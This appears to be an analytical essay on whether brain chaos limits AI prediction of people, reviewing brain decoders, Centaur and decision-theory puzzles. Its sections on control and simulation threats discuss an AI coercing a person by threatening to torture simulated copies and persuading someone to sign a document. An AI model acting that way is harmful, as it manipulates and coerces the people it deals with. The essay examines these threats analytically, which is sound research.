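Even if each extra bit of measurement precision added 0.5 seconds to the forecast, extending it by an hour would take 7,200 extra bits. That means improving the measurement by a factor with more than 2,000 digits. A more capable predictor could not extend the forecast that far from the same scan, because the scan does not contain the needed precision.

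AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) goes further and claims that, where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching it within about a second, because Lyapunov times for neurons are typically below a second. That doesn't follow. The Lyapunov time is how long it takes to lose one bit of precision, and a very accurate copy would start with many bits. At the rate measured in seizures, 20 bits of initial precision would last 6–10 seconds. The difference is small compared with an hour, but it could matter to a system that predicts somebody's next few words.

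### The evidence for chaos in the brain

AI Impacts relies largely on Korn and Faure's 2003 review of experiments, with some newer evidence. The clearest results come from small numbers of neurons. Hodgkin and Huxley derived equations for a patch of membrane on the squid's giant axon, a nerve fibre thick enough to experiment on easily. The equations produce steady, regular or chaotic activity depending on the conditions, and experiments on the axon show similar behaviour, though some of them used stimulation very unlike anything in a living squid. A neuron of the spiny lobster operates close to the boundary between regular and chaotic firing. Evidence from one sea slug is weaker because the recording was short and its statistics changed during it.

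Connecting neurons can create chaos or remove it. In the guinea pig network, oscillating cells became unambiguously chaotic when connected, much as two simple pendulums do when one hangs from the other. In other experiments, chaotic neurons stopped being chaotic once they joined a network. So we can't infer from a chaotic neuron that its network is chaotic, let alone the whole brain.

Networks that process the senses can switch quickly between regular and chaotic activity. When a light flashes slowly, the retina responds to each flash with the same pattern of firing. Above 9 flashes a second the response repeats only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it becomes chaotic. In rabbits, the part of the brain that first processes smells is normally chaotic, but when the rabbit smells something it has learned to recognise, the activity settles into a regular pattern specific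 to that smell.

The evidence for chaos in the whole human brain is disputed. Researchers mostly use EEG (electroencephalography), in which each electrode on the scalp records the combined activity of millions of neurons. Some papers find signs of chaos in normal EEG recordings, while others show that certain kinds of noise would look the same. If normal brain activity is chaotic, the chaos involves many variables, which makes it hard to identify from a recording. AI Impacts observes that either chaos or noise would seriously hinder prediction.

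The figure of 0.3–0.5 seconds comes from seizures because they are much easier to analyse than normal brain activity. During a seizure the activity becomes simpler, and a few variables are enough to describe its chaotic motion. That simplicity is also a reason not to apply the figure to ordinary thought. The measured rate at which uncertainty grows starts to fall minutes before a seizure begins, so predictions of normal activity may lose precision faster. But normal activity could be mostly noise, in which case the measurement may not mean anything for it. The figure also describes voltages on the scalp, and a prediction of somebody's EEG could fail completely within seconds while a prediction of what they were about to say remained correct.

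It is also uncertain how small a difference the brain's chaos can amplify. At the scale of atoms, heat and quantum effects make motion uncertain. AI Impacts argues that no intelligence could track the heat motion in detail without violating the second law of thermodynamics, as in Maxwell's thought experiment about a demon that sorts fast molecules from slow ones. This claim is too strong, because a demon can obey the second law if its measurements produce enough heat elsewhere. Even if a scan could do this, quantum uncertainty would still limit it.

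If proteins amplified atomic uncertainty, neurons amplified it further and networks further still, tiny random events would eventually change what a person does. If one of these scales isn't chaotic, the fluctuations below it average out and a model can ignore them. AI Impacts knows of no evidence that molecules in the human brain amplify quantum effects, although it cites cases elsewhere in biology, such as the magnetic sense of some birds. It still thinks that uncertainty is likely to be amplified all the way from atoms to behaviour for at least some important parts of the brain in some circumstances.

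An emulation is a simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The computing power it needs depends on the level of detail. Estimates collected by AI Impacts range from 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations a second for modelling a brain at the level of neurons, while modelling the random motion of its molecules would take about 10⁴³. Even the molecular simulation would produce only one possible future of that brain, which might not match the real one.

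### Trajectories, judgements and distributions

Predicting the exact state of a brain is much harder than predicting what its owner will decide. As a small example, human subjects in the retina experiments said the light was flickering when it flashed fast enough to make the retina's response chaotic. A predictor could predict that answer every time without being able to predict the pattern of firing.

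Many opinions are stable in the same way. In Park and colleagues' study, people repeated about 80% of their survey answers after two weeks. No scan could have predicted the state of anyone's neurons that far ahead, but any chaos in their brains left most of the answers unchanged. It may have contributed to the changes in the other 20%, but so may a change of mood, a careless reading or something in the news.

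Suppose that chaos makes it impossible to predict from a scan today what mood the moody reviewer from the first section will be in next week. A near-optimal predictor would still give an ordinary output a 60% chance of approval and lose 0.97 bits on average. Now suppose the output is a plan to poison him, which he would reject 99.9% of the time in either mood. The average loss falls to 0.01 bits. The predictor still can't predict his mood, but his mood hardly affects whether he rejects the plan. Chaos limits how accurately a response can be predicted only if the response depends on the chaotic part of the brain.

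For responses that do depend on chaos, a predictor can try to learn the distribution of those responses. Heninger and Johnson accept that this works for relatively simple chaotic systems, and that sampling from the distribution produces behaviour much like the original's. But they add that the distribution may change unpredictably over time, or that the system may have several kinds of behaviour and settle into one depending on how it starts. For example, a person who might either take a job abroad or stay at home could develop quite different habits and opinions in each case, and averages of their behaviour today would not describe either future well.

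AI Impacts also suggests that an emulation might predict people worse than ordinary human empathy does, just as a detailed weather model eventually does worse than historical averages. This is plausible for a single run, but a predictor could run the emulation a thousand times from slightly different starting states and count how often each response occurs. Systematic errors in the emulation could still make the counts misleading, but those errors would come from the modelling, not from chaos.

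Christiano's proposal doesn't need an exact forecast. Once the virtual person is written as a deterministic program, her starting state is known exactly and every run gives the same result, so chaos can't make her conclusions indefinite. But it can make them differ from the real person's and make them hard to estimate without running the program. Neither problem is serious if virtual people with almost identical starting states all reach the same conclusion. If they don't, the goal depends on details of the scan that nobody would consider morally important.

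### Controlling what cannot be forecast

Critics of the argument from chaos point out that the same reasoning would show that humans cannot make plans. People live among chaotic systems and still fly to the Moon, because they find regularities and avoid depending on what they can't predict. An AI could likewise choose a plan that works in any weather. Nobody has shown that humans have found most of the useful regularities, so a limit on some forecasts is weak evidence of how far an AI could surpass us overall. Heninger and Johnson themselves say that many tasks leave ample room for improvement.

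A controller can also correct errors as they arise. Suppose the uncertainty about a system doubles every half second. It grows fourfold in one second, so a controller that measures the system every second and cuts the error to a quarter can keep the system steady indefinitely. Without corrections, the error after one minute would be 2¹²⁰ times as large, if it kept doubling at that rate. A good pinball player does something similar by keeping the ball where the flippers can control it. Engineers can also hold a double pendulum upright by rapidly vibrating its support.

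AI Impacts agrees that people could be controllable even if they are unpredictable, but only if the controller acts faster than the errors grow and through the same kind of influence as whatever causes them. If the important disturbances come from a person's surroundings, somebody who controls the surroundings can correct for them, but if they come from atoms inside the brain, the corrections must reach those atoms. AI Impacts concludes that completely controlling a brain would take precise microscopic inputs more than once a second.

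The worry is seldom about complete control, though. A system trying to get somebody to sign a document doesn't need to control which neurons fire beforehand, and if one argument fails it can try another. The need for continual feedback does provide some protection, because the system can't keep steering a person who stops talking to it. How much influence real systems have over people is a separate, empirical question.

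### Threats to simulate a person

AI Impacts thinks that chaos weakens some arguments that rely on accurate copies of people. In one, an AI threatens to simulate many copies of a person in exactly her present situation and torture every copy that disobeys. She obeys because she can't tell whether she is the original or a copy. If the AI runs 999 copies and she considers herself equally likely to be any of the thousand, her chance of being a copy is 99.9%.

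AI Impacts replies that this requires copies good enough to leave her unsure whether she is the original. That is right, but the copies only need to remember her life and hear the same threat. Chaos may make their thoughts diverge within seconds, but each still has the same reason to worry. A copy can't discover that she is one by comparing her neurons with the original's, because she can't observe either.

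Lack of access to a detailed scan is a more serious limitation. Without one, the AI would have to invent most of the woman's memories, and would produce a different person in a similar situation. Even then, she could not rule out being such a person by checking her memories, because invented memories might feel just as real. Whether she should care about being such a person depends on her views about personal identity and on how she assigns probabilities to who she is.

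The AI also has to predict whether the threat will work. Torturing copies of someone who has already refused uses computing power and gains nothing unless it makes later threats more credible. If she would firmly refuse, an AI that predicts this correctly has little reason to threaten her, though a worse predictor might do so by mistake. Her refusal may well be one of the stable judgements that chaos doesn't affect, so better prediction could make her safer.

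### Newcomb's problem and trade without contact

In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory, a modest level of accuracy is enough to change the answer. A player can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that holds $1,000. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right with probability r whichever choice she makes. Evidential reasoning, which treats her choice as evidence about what is in the box, gives these expected winnings:

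**one box: 1,000,000 × r**

**both boxes: 1,000,000 × (1 − r) + 1,000**

One box is better when 2,000,000 × r exceeds 1,001,000, so the predictor has to be right more than 50.05% of the time, which doesn't require a brain scan. Under causal reasoning, she should take both boxes however accurate the predictor is, because her choice can't change whether the money is already in the box.

The 50.05% accuracy has to come from predicting individuals. If 70% of players take one box, a modal predictor that expects this of everybody is right 70% of the time, but it puts the million in the box for every player, so each of them does better by taking both. The million must be more likely to be there for players who take one box than for those who take both, by more than 0.1 percentage points, and this must remain true given everything the player knows about herself. If the prediction depends only on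 her age, and she knows her age, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box. If she decides by tossing a fair coin after the prediction, even a perfect scan of her brain doesn't help predict her choice.

Acausal trade has a similar structure. Two agents that cannot communicate, as they might be in distant parts of the universe, each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. AI Impacts argues that each must predict the other well enough to know it will keep its side of the agreement, so they cannot trade if chaos determines what either of them does. It acknowledges that agents could still follow shared norms that don't require detailed models of each other.

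The agents don't need certainty, however. Suppose that helping costs an agent c and that receiving help is worth b. The other agent helps if it predicts that the first will, and its predictions are right with probability r in either case. By helping, the first agent raises its estimate of the chance of being helped from 1 − r to r. Evidential reasoning then favours helping when b × (2r − 1) is greater than c, or

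**r > ½ × (1 + c/b)**

Newcomb's problem fits the same formula, with a benefit of $1,000,000 and a cost of $1,000.

| Benefit compared with cost | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 95.5% |
| 2 times | 75% |
| 10 times | 55% |
| 1,000 times (Newcomb's problem) | 50.05% |

Chaos could therefore prevent a trade with a thin margin but not a very profitable one. Other obstacles seem larger. Both agents have to predict each other, and a human has no realistic way to model a distant superintelligence in any detail. The calculation also assumes that the other agent rewards predicted help, and the human would have to predict that too without ever meeting the agent.

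### When the model might be a person

An accurate enough model of a person might have experiences of its own. *Computation Hazards*, a summary of online discussions about the dangers of large computations, gives the example of a program that models people so accurately that the simulated people consciously suffer. This is the "mindcrime" (Bostrom's term, from *Superintelligence*) that Yudkowsky set aside in 2015. A developer who only wanted a prediction might commit it without intending to create anyone.

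The number of simulated people could be large. Suppose that a system predicts how its user would react to a plan by running a ten-minute emulation of her reading it. If it compares a million versions of the plan, the emulations live through 19 years in total, and the system deletes each one after recording her reaction. Some of the plans would be frightening or cruel, because a wide search would include bad options as well as good ones. Chaos could make this worse, because where a single run is unreliable, the system needs many runs to estimate how often she would respond in each way.

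People disagree about whether these emulations would be conscious. Some hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a mind affect one another, so an emulation that reproduces those effects would be conscious, whatever it runs on. Others hold that simulating a brain doesn't produce experiences, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. Behaviour can't easily settle the matter, because an accurate emulation of a conscious person would say that it was conscious whichever view is right.

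Accurate prediction does not always require such a model. A system can predict that a user would refuse to be poisoned without simulating her horror at the suggestion, and statistical predictors match many survey answers without containing anything like a whole person. The danger is greatest when a response depends on so much of someone's mind that no shortcut predicts it, and these are the cases that seem to need a brain scan. In Christiano's 2012 proposal, for example, a virtual person reflects with vast resources and makes copies of herself. An AI that estimated her conclusions by abstract reasoning might harm nobody, while one that ran the program would be responsible for everything that happened to her and her copies. Arbital's "behaviorist genie" would avoid this danger but would predict its user badly.

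## What brain recordings add to prediction today

No existing scanner can record a human brain in the detail that an emulation would need. To record without surgery, researchers mostly use electroencephalography (EEG), functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) or magnetoencephalography (MEG). fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, which lag several seconds behind the activity of neurons. MEG measures the magnetic fields that this activity produces. It follows changes from one millisecond to the next, but typically locates them only to within 5–10 millimetres. Electrodes implanted in the brain give much clearer signals, but only from a small area.

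Some AI systems use these recordings to predict how a brain will respond to a film, and others use them to decode the words somebody is hearing or typing. A pseudo-genie would need a system that predicts a choice or judgement its user hasn't made yet, and results on that task are much weaker.

### Predicting the brain's response to a film

d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, describe TRIBE v2, a model from Meta that predicts fMRI recordings from what a person sees and hears. Existing AI models first turn the video, sound and transcript into lists of numbers. A new network then learns what brain activity goes with them, and outputs a value for about 29,000 locations in the brain once a second.

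The team trained the model on 452 hours of brain scans from only 25 people, then used 666 hours from 695 others to test whether it worked on new people and new material. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured activity, averaged over people and brain regions. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

d'Ascoli and colleagues measured how the score changes with the amount of data, using recordings from four people who each spent about 67 hours in a scanner watching the sitcom *Friends* and several films. The score rose with the logarithm of the hours per person and showed no plateau. Each doubling therefore adds the same amount, so going from 30 hours to 60 helps only as much as going from 1 hour to 2. They infer that the ceiling for predicting brain activity is still some way above current scores,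 though the curve can't show where it is.

TRIBE v2 also predicted the typical response of people it had never been trained on. For each test dataset, the team averaged the recordings of everyone who had watched or heard the same thing. The model's prediction matched this average better than most individual participants' recordings did. In the cleanest dataset, from 176 people who watched films in an unusually powerful scanner, its prediction's correlation with the average was close to 0.4, about twice the median participant's.

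This result mostly reflects how noisy a single brain scan is. A recording combines a response that all viewers share, a response specific to the viewer, and noise. Averaging over many people removes most of the noise and most of the individual differences. If the shared response makes up a fraction f of the variance in one person's recording, that recording will correlate with the average at roughly √f. A correlation of 0.2 therefore implies that only about 4% of the variance in a typical recording is shared. That figure covers the whole cortex, including areas that hardly respond to films. The model does well because it estimates the shared response without the noise. This is group prediction, so the result doesn't show that TRIBE v2 could replace a scan of one particular viewer.

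Predicting individuals takes some of their own data. When the team trained the model further on at most an hour of recordings from each new person, its scores for individuals improved in every dataset. These scores were two to four times as high as those of a simpler, linear model trained from scratch on each person.

None of this predicts what the viewer will do. d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that TRIBE v2 treats the brain as a passive observer and doesn't model how it produces behaviour. A second model could predict a viewer's opinion of the film from her predicted brain activity. But TRIBE v2 computes that activity from the film and, at most, her earlier scans, so by the data processing inequality it can't add information to them. The predicted activity might still help a weak predictor use the film better, which would be a gain in capability, but increasing access would require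 a real scan of her watching it.

### Decoding words that people type or hear

Decoding runs in the opposite direction, from brain activity to words. Researchers usually report the word error rate, the number of words someone would have to replace, insert or delete to correct the output, divided by the number of words in the true sentence. The rate can exceed 100% if the system adds enough wrong words. *LibriBrain* (June 2025), which introduced a large set of MEG recordings, noted that no complete system for turning brain activity into text without surgery had yet got below 100%.

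The best results since then come from studies of people typing. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) introduced Meta's Brain2Qwerty, which got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and about twice as many with EEG. For the second version, Zhang, Levy and colleagues recorded nine people for ten hours each as they typed a total of 22,000 sentences (*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, 2026). The average word error rate was 39%, and accuracy again rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* reports error rates of 22% for the best participant and under 2% for typing with implants.

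More recordings might close part of that gap, but the gains are logarithmic, so each equal improvement requires multiplying the amount of data. If each doubling cut the error rate by 5 percentage points, reducing it from 39% to 4% would take seven doublings, from 10 to 1,280 hours of recording per person.

Part of the accuracy comes from a language model that turns the noisy signal into a likely sentence. According to The Decoder, the word error rate without it was 55%. The language model also made some mistakes harder to spot, because a reader can't tell how much of a fluent sentence came from the brain. When one participant typed "cars are not allowed on this road", the system produced "had she not fallen down the stairs". The language model's sentences contained more wrong characters than the raw output, 31% against 28%, because the model produces fluent English even when the brain signal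 doesn't support it.

Decoding heard speech is harder. The best word error rate reported for whole sentences is 88%, according to *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026). *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of the field, cites a system that used ten hours of MEG per person and still got 65.8% of characters wrong. Mantegna, Elvers and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 PNPL Competition* that decoding speech with an unrestricted vocabulary remains out of reach without surgery, whereas implants have achieved a word error rate of 2.5%. Their competition sets the easier task of identifying single words from a list of 50. It counts an answer as correct if the right word is among the system's ten best guesses, which random guessing achieves 20% of the time. Yang and Duan (2026) report in *Technical Report — MEG2text* that their own company's system averaged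 64% on this kind of measure across four datasets.

### A decoder that didn't need the brain

Some of the apparent progress in decoding heard speech came from word timing, not brain activity. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) re-examined an influential decoder from 2025. The decoder took a three-second window of MEG from the start of each word and processed all the windows in a sentence together. Most words last much less than three seconds, so neighbouring windows overlapped, and a network could work out from the size of the overlap when the next word began. "The" is much shorter than most words, so a network can often guess it from timing alone.

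To test this, they replaced the MEG with an artificial signal that contained no brain activity but kept the same overlaps. On the 50 most common words, where guessing would be right 2% of the time, the decoder scored 22.3% with real recordings and 22.0% with the artificial ones. A version that received only one real window at a time, and so couldn't compare overlaps, scored 9.5%. The recordings did contain information about the words, but far less than one would infer from the 22.3% score. Typing results seem more reliable, since a similar test found that timing explained little of the first Brain2Qwerty's performance, and the second version doesn't receive the time of each keystroke.

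The problem also complicates claims about how much data a decoder needs. In *MEG-XL*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) reported that a model first trained on other people's recordings needed one hour of a new person's data to match what ordinary training achieved with 50 hours. But they later listed this study among those that used or evaluated the affected method, so timing may account for some of the result.

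The corrected decoder handles each word separately, then uses a language model to choose a plausible sentence. It was tested on simple patient requests, assembled from recordings of single words, with a vocabulary of 92 words. The decoder was given the number of words in each sentence and the time each word started. The word error rate was 65.6% with one recording of each word and 36.6% with five recordings taken on different occasions.

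This experiment measures unusually directly how much access to brain recordings improves prediction. The language model alone, which predicts words based on what patients tend to say, had an error rate of 73.8%, and the five recordings alone had 74.3%. Combining them roughly halved the error rate, to 36.6%. When the researchers gave the language model recordings that belonged to other words, the error rate was 88.3%, worse than with no recordings.

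| What the system decodes | Recording | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences while people type them | MEG | 39% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Heard words from a list of 92, five recordings each | MEG | 36.6% | Jayalath and Parker Jones |
| Heard words from a list of 92, one recording each | MEG | 65.6% | Jayalath and Parker Jones |
| Whole heard sentences | Without surgery | 88% | *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* |
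| Speech | Implanted electrodes | 2.5% | Mantegna and colleagues |

Even perfect decoding of this kind wouldn't predict behaviour. Brain2Qwerty's participants heard a sentence, waited briefly and then typed it, and the useful signal came mainly from the part of the brain that controls finger movements. The system decoded typing that was already under way, which a keyboard records more accurately. Decoding an audiobook from a listener's brain activity recovers words the listener didn't choose.

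Decoding would help prediction much more if it worked on unspoken thoughts. A user's silent reaction to a plan is good evidence of what she will say about it, and she might not volunteer that reaction. Jayalath and Parker Jones say that moving from heard speech to imagined speech is essential for practical use, but their results don't cover imagined speech.

### Choices before people report making them

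Researchers were already predicting choices from brain activity in 2008. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, Soon, Brass and colleagues asked people in an fMRI scanner to press a left or right button whenever they liked and to report when they had decided. According to the review *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, brain activity predicted the choice with 55–60% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, up to 7 seconds before participants reported being aware of their decision. Soon and colleagues give a figure of up to 10 seconds, which allows for the delay in the blood signal. Bode, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger scanner in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (2011).

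Seven seconds is a surprisingly long lead time, but the accuracy is only 60%. Even if the predictor states its confidence correctly, its log loss is 0.97 bits per press, barely better than the 1 bit for a coin toss.

Implanted electrodes give a clearer signal closer to the movement. *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions* describes a 2011 study in which Fried and colleagues recorded single neurons in patients who moved when they chose and reported when they had first felt the urge. Activity in the middle of the frontal cortex began to increase several hundred milliseconds before the reported urge. When patients chose which hand to move, the increase was larger on the side of the brain opposite that hand, so the recordings contained information about the choice as well as its timing.

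*Free will debates*, a critique of these experiments, argues that brain activity before awareness can be interpreted in more than one way. Journalists often present such results as evidence that the brain decides before the person does, but an accuracy of 60% would fit a weak early leaning that people often abandon. The accuracy might also partly reflect habit. If someone tends to alternate between buttons, activity left over from her last press could help predict the next one, but a list of her past presses might predict it equally well without a scanner. Comparing the accuracy of the scan-based predictions with chance can't rule this out.

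The choice was also unusual because participants had no reason to prefer either button. A user deciding whether to approve a plan has reasons, and a predictor can learn about many of them by reading the plan. The predictor would probably also need to predict her decision more than seven seconds ahead.

### Whether a scan adds to a questionnaire

To predict behaviour over months, researchers look for brain differences that correlate with differences in behaviour, such as a stronger connection between two regions in people who score higher on a test. Marek and colleagues reported in 2022 that these correlations become reliable only with thousands of participants.

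The reason is that the associations are weak. Suppose a brain measure has a true correlation of 0.1 with some behaviour. In a study of 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to pass the usual significance test, so any such study that detects the association will exaggerate it at least fourfold. A study needs about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or about 2,400 if the researchers test 1,000 brain measures at once and raise the threshold to avoid false alarms.

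A bigger sample makes the estimate of an association more reliable, but it doesn't make the association stronger. A correlation of 0.1 explains 1% of the variance in the behaviour and reduces the typical error of a prediction by only 0.5%. Combining many brain measures can improve predictions but requires data from more people. Word decoders avoid this problem because they learn from many hours of one person's recordings and compare that person's responses with each other instead of with other people's.

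Even a useful correlation might add nothing to what a predictor already has. In the first section's notation, with X for what the predictor knows without the scan and B for the brain recording, the most it could gain is

**gain from the scan = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X, B)**

A brain scan adds nothing to prediction if it only repeats what a questionnaire would reveal. For example, a scan that revealed a moody reviewer's current mood would help a great deal, but not if he had already mentioned that he was in a bad mood.

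An unreliable scan adds very little in either case. Suppose it identifies his mood correctly 60% of the time, the upper end of the accuracy range in the button experiment. His chance of approving is then 67% when the scan indicates a good mood and 53% when it indicates a bad one. Because both chances are above 50%, the best guess is still "approve" every time, and the accuracy of the guesses stays at 60%. The average loss falls only from 0.971 bits to 0.956.

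A convincing test would train one predictor on people's questionnaires and past choices, train another on the same information plus their scans, and compare the two on new judgements. Jayalath and Parker Jones made a similar comparison for heard words by running the language model with and without brain data. We can't tell from the button experiment's percentages whether brain data improves on questionnaires and past choices, because those percentages are compared with chance. The work on TRIBE v2 doesn't involve judgements.

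### How far away a complete scan is

All of these recordings fall far short of what an emulation needs. Emulating a brain requires recording its activity, reconstructing its wiring and building a digital model from both (*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*). *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) identifies data as the bottleneck, ahead of computer hardware and algorithms. Nobody has recorded the activity of any organism's entire brain at the level of single neurons.

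Researchers have mapped every connection in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Yet a companion guide to the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 acknowledges a common complaint that there is still no convincing digital worm. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but it omits much of the information about how strongly and quickly they affect each other, and how this changes as the animal learns. The guide also describes the Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 with the aim of simulating a rodent brain. Several of the project's goals proved harder than expected. Researchers have since reconstructed insect brains and collected much richer data, which the guide gives as reasons for more hope now.

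The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes it as increasingly plausible that researchers could capture brains of under a million neurons, such as those of fruit flies and bees, within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If a million neurons cost $200 million, a human brain would cost about $17 trillion at the same price per neuron. Better methods should lower costs. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

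Electron microscopy, the standard way to map individual synapses, works on thin slices of dead tissue, so it can't map a living user's brain. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes a scale that rates a brain model partly by whether its makers can update the measurements behind it. Researchers can repeat an MRI scan, but it doesn't show synapses, and they can't repeat the slicing. To predict a living user from a map of their synapses, a pseudo-genie would need an instrument that can measure synapses without destroying them.

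Until such an instrument exists, asking a user is probably the easiest way to learn more about her judgements. Interviews and surveys greatly improved Park and colleagues' simulations, and no brain-recording result described here shows a comparable gain in predicting opinions. A more capable AI might extract more from today's scans, just as better training has improved the decoding of words people hear. But it can't recover detail that the scanner never recorded, so a safety argument that assumes a complete brain scan depends on progress in measurement as well as in AI.

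## Language models that predict choices and survey answers

Records of people's choices and survey answers are far more plentiful than brain recordings, and a language model can learn from them directly. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, predicts what a participant will choose next. SimBench, a standard set of test questions, measures how accurately models predict the answers of whole groups. Follow-up studies to both vary the size of the model while keeping its access to information the same, which lets researchers estimate how much greater capability helps.

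### How Centaur learns

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a model built from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. Binz and colleagues transcribed 160 psychology experiments into plain English to make Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. The tasks include choosing between gambles, remembering strings of digits and learning by trial and error which of several slot machines pays best.

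Each transcript covers one participant's whole session. It begins with the instructions, then records what the participant saw on each trial, which key they pressed and what happened next. In one task, a participant sees a small white triangle, presses R to assign it to a category and learns that R was correct. Centaur predicts each key press from everything before it in the transcript, including the participant's earlier choices.

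Ordinary training teaches a language model to predict every word of a text. Binz and colleagues counted only the loss on participants' responses, so that Centaur would learn to predict people and not the wording of instructions. The loss is the log loss from the first section, measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

The team used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. They left Llama's own parameters fixed and added a small adapter to each layer. Where a layer used to multiply its input X by a matrix W, it now outputs

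**XW + αXL₁L₂**

and training changes only the thin matrices L₁ and L₂. The constant α sets how strongly the adapter counts. The adapters' rank, which is the width of these matrices, was 8, and they added only 0.15% to the number of parameters. Training took about five days on a single high-end chip.

### New people and altered tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%, as well as on experiments that were not in the training data. The table shows the average loss, with the corresponding probability in brackets. For instance, a model that gave every choice the participants made a probability of 64% would have a loss of 0.44.

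| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Slot machines, three instead of two | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

The specialised models are equations psychologists developed for particular kinds of task. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur beat them in all but one of the familiar experiments, but the results table in the preprint, *Centaur* (2024), shows two exceptions: a game with two slot machines, where the specialised model had a lower loss (0.36 against Centaur's 0.40), and a grammar task, where the difference was tiny.

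The test with a new story used a task in which people learn which choices lead to treasure. Centaur's training data included a version with spaceships but none with magic carpets. The game with three slot machines was a larger change, though the training data contained games with more than three. Logical reasoning was a new domain. The specialised model for the slot machines did little better than guessing, which would assign each machine a probability of 33%. Its parameters had been fitted to the two-machine game, so its failure mainly shows that those parameters don't transfer to the three-machine game.

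In two of the familiar experiments, Centaur's lead seems to come from reading the participant's earlier choices. People in these experiments chose between gambles or between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. The researchers estimated a ceiling on how well these choices could be predicted, and Centaur did substantially better than the estimate. No predictor can beat a true ceiling, but this estimate ignored the context of each choice, including earlier choices that might reveal, for example, that someone dislikes risk. When the researchers made Centaur predict each choice separately, it did only about as well as the specialised models and got roughly halfway to the estimated ceiling.

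### Objections to Centaur

Centaur could be accurate without using information about the task. For example, someone who has pressed the left key twenty times in a row will probably press it again, whatever the instructions were. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Xie and Zhu and by Liu and Ding, which reported that Centaur kept most of its accuracy without the instructions or with only the history of choices. Each study covered only four experiments.

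Oh and Gobet ran a broader test on about thirty experiments, using smaller models they had trained in much the same way. They kept the layout of the transcripts but used generic wording in place of the details of what participants saw and what feedback they received. This removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and pushed their predictions below chance, so the models were not relying on past choices alone. But missing information alone should not make predictions worse than chance, because a model can always guess at random. The altered transcripts probably also misled the models, in which case 75.7% overstates how much the details contribute.

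*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) makes a different objection, that Centaur predicts people well but its behaviour differs systematically from theirs when it simulates a whole session. In the usual test, Centaur reads the participant's real choices up to each trial, so a bad guess on one trial doesn't affect the next. In a simulation, it has to continue from its own guesses. One of the simulated tasks was a game in which the better of two options changes partway through.

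Binz and colleagues had reported successful simulations of three other tasks. In a game with two slot machines, simulated players scored 54.1 on average and real players 52.8. In the treasure task, the simulations reproduced the mixture of strategies found among real people. Centaur can therefore simulate some tasks realistically, but we can't infer from these results which others it can. A pseudo-genie that rarely consults its user would face the same difficulty, because most of the past orders it relies on would be its own predictions.

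Other critics doubt that Centaur explains anything. Orr and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that it leads to "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". They also observe that its creators first presented it as a unified model of human cognition, then softened the claim for publication. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that nobody can interpret a fine-tuned model's performance without carefully examining its training data.

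In the published paper, Binz and colleagues call a model like Centaur a first step towards a theory. They also show how an opaque predictor can help researchers find an explanation. They looked for choices between products that Centaur predicted well and a simple rule did not, then used those choices to improve the rule. The new rule fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did. A pseudo-genie could act on accurate predictions without an explanation of them, but its developers might need an explanation to judge whether the predictions will stay accurate in situations they can't test.

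Some of Centaur's creators have since tested it on more unfamiliar tasks. Their paper, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), introduced Psych-201, a larger dataset with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur's predictions were better than Llama's by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This is good evidence that Centaur learned something that carries over to new tasks, though it doesn't address the objections about simulation or explanation.

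### When a larger model helps

A model doesn't need Centaur's 70 billion parameters to predict new people in familiar experiments. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters on Psych-101. They focused on eight that were easy to compare, which had average losses between 0.509 and 0.537 on 38 tasks. Their reproduction of Centaur had an average loss of 0.524 on the same tasks.

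Fine-tuning reduced these models' losses by 0.188 nats on average. Using a model with 14 billion parameters instead of 0.6 billion reduced the loss by only 0.019. A small model could make up for its size with a larger adapter. The 0.6-billion model with rank-64 adapters scored 0.513, and the 14-billion model with rank-4 adapters scored 0.516.

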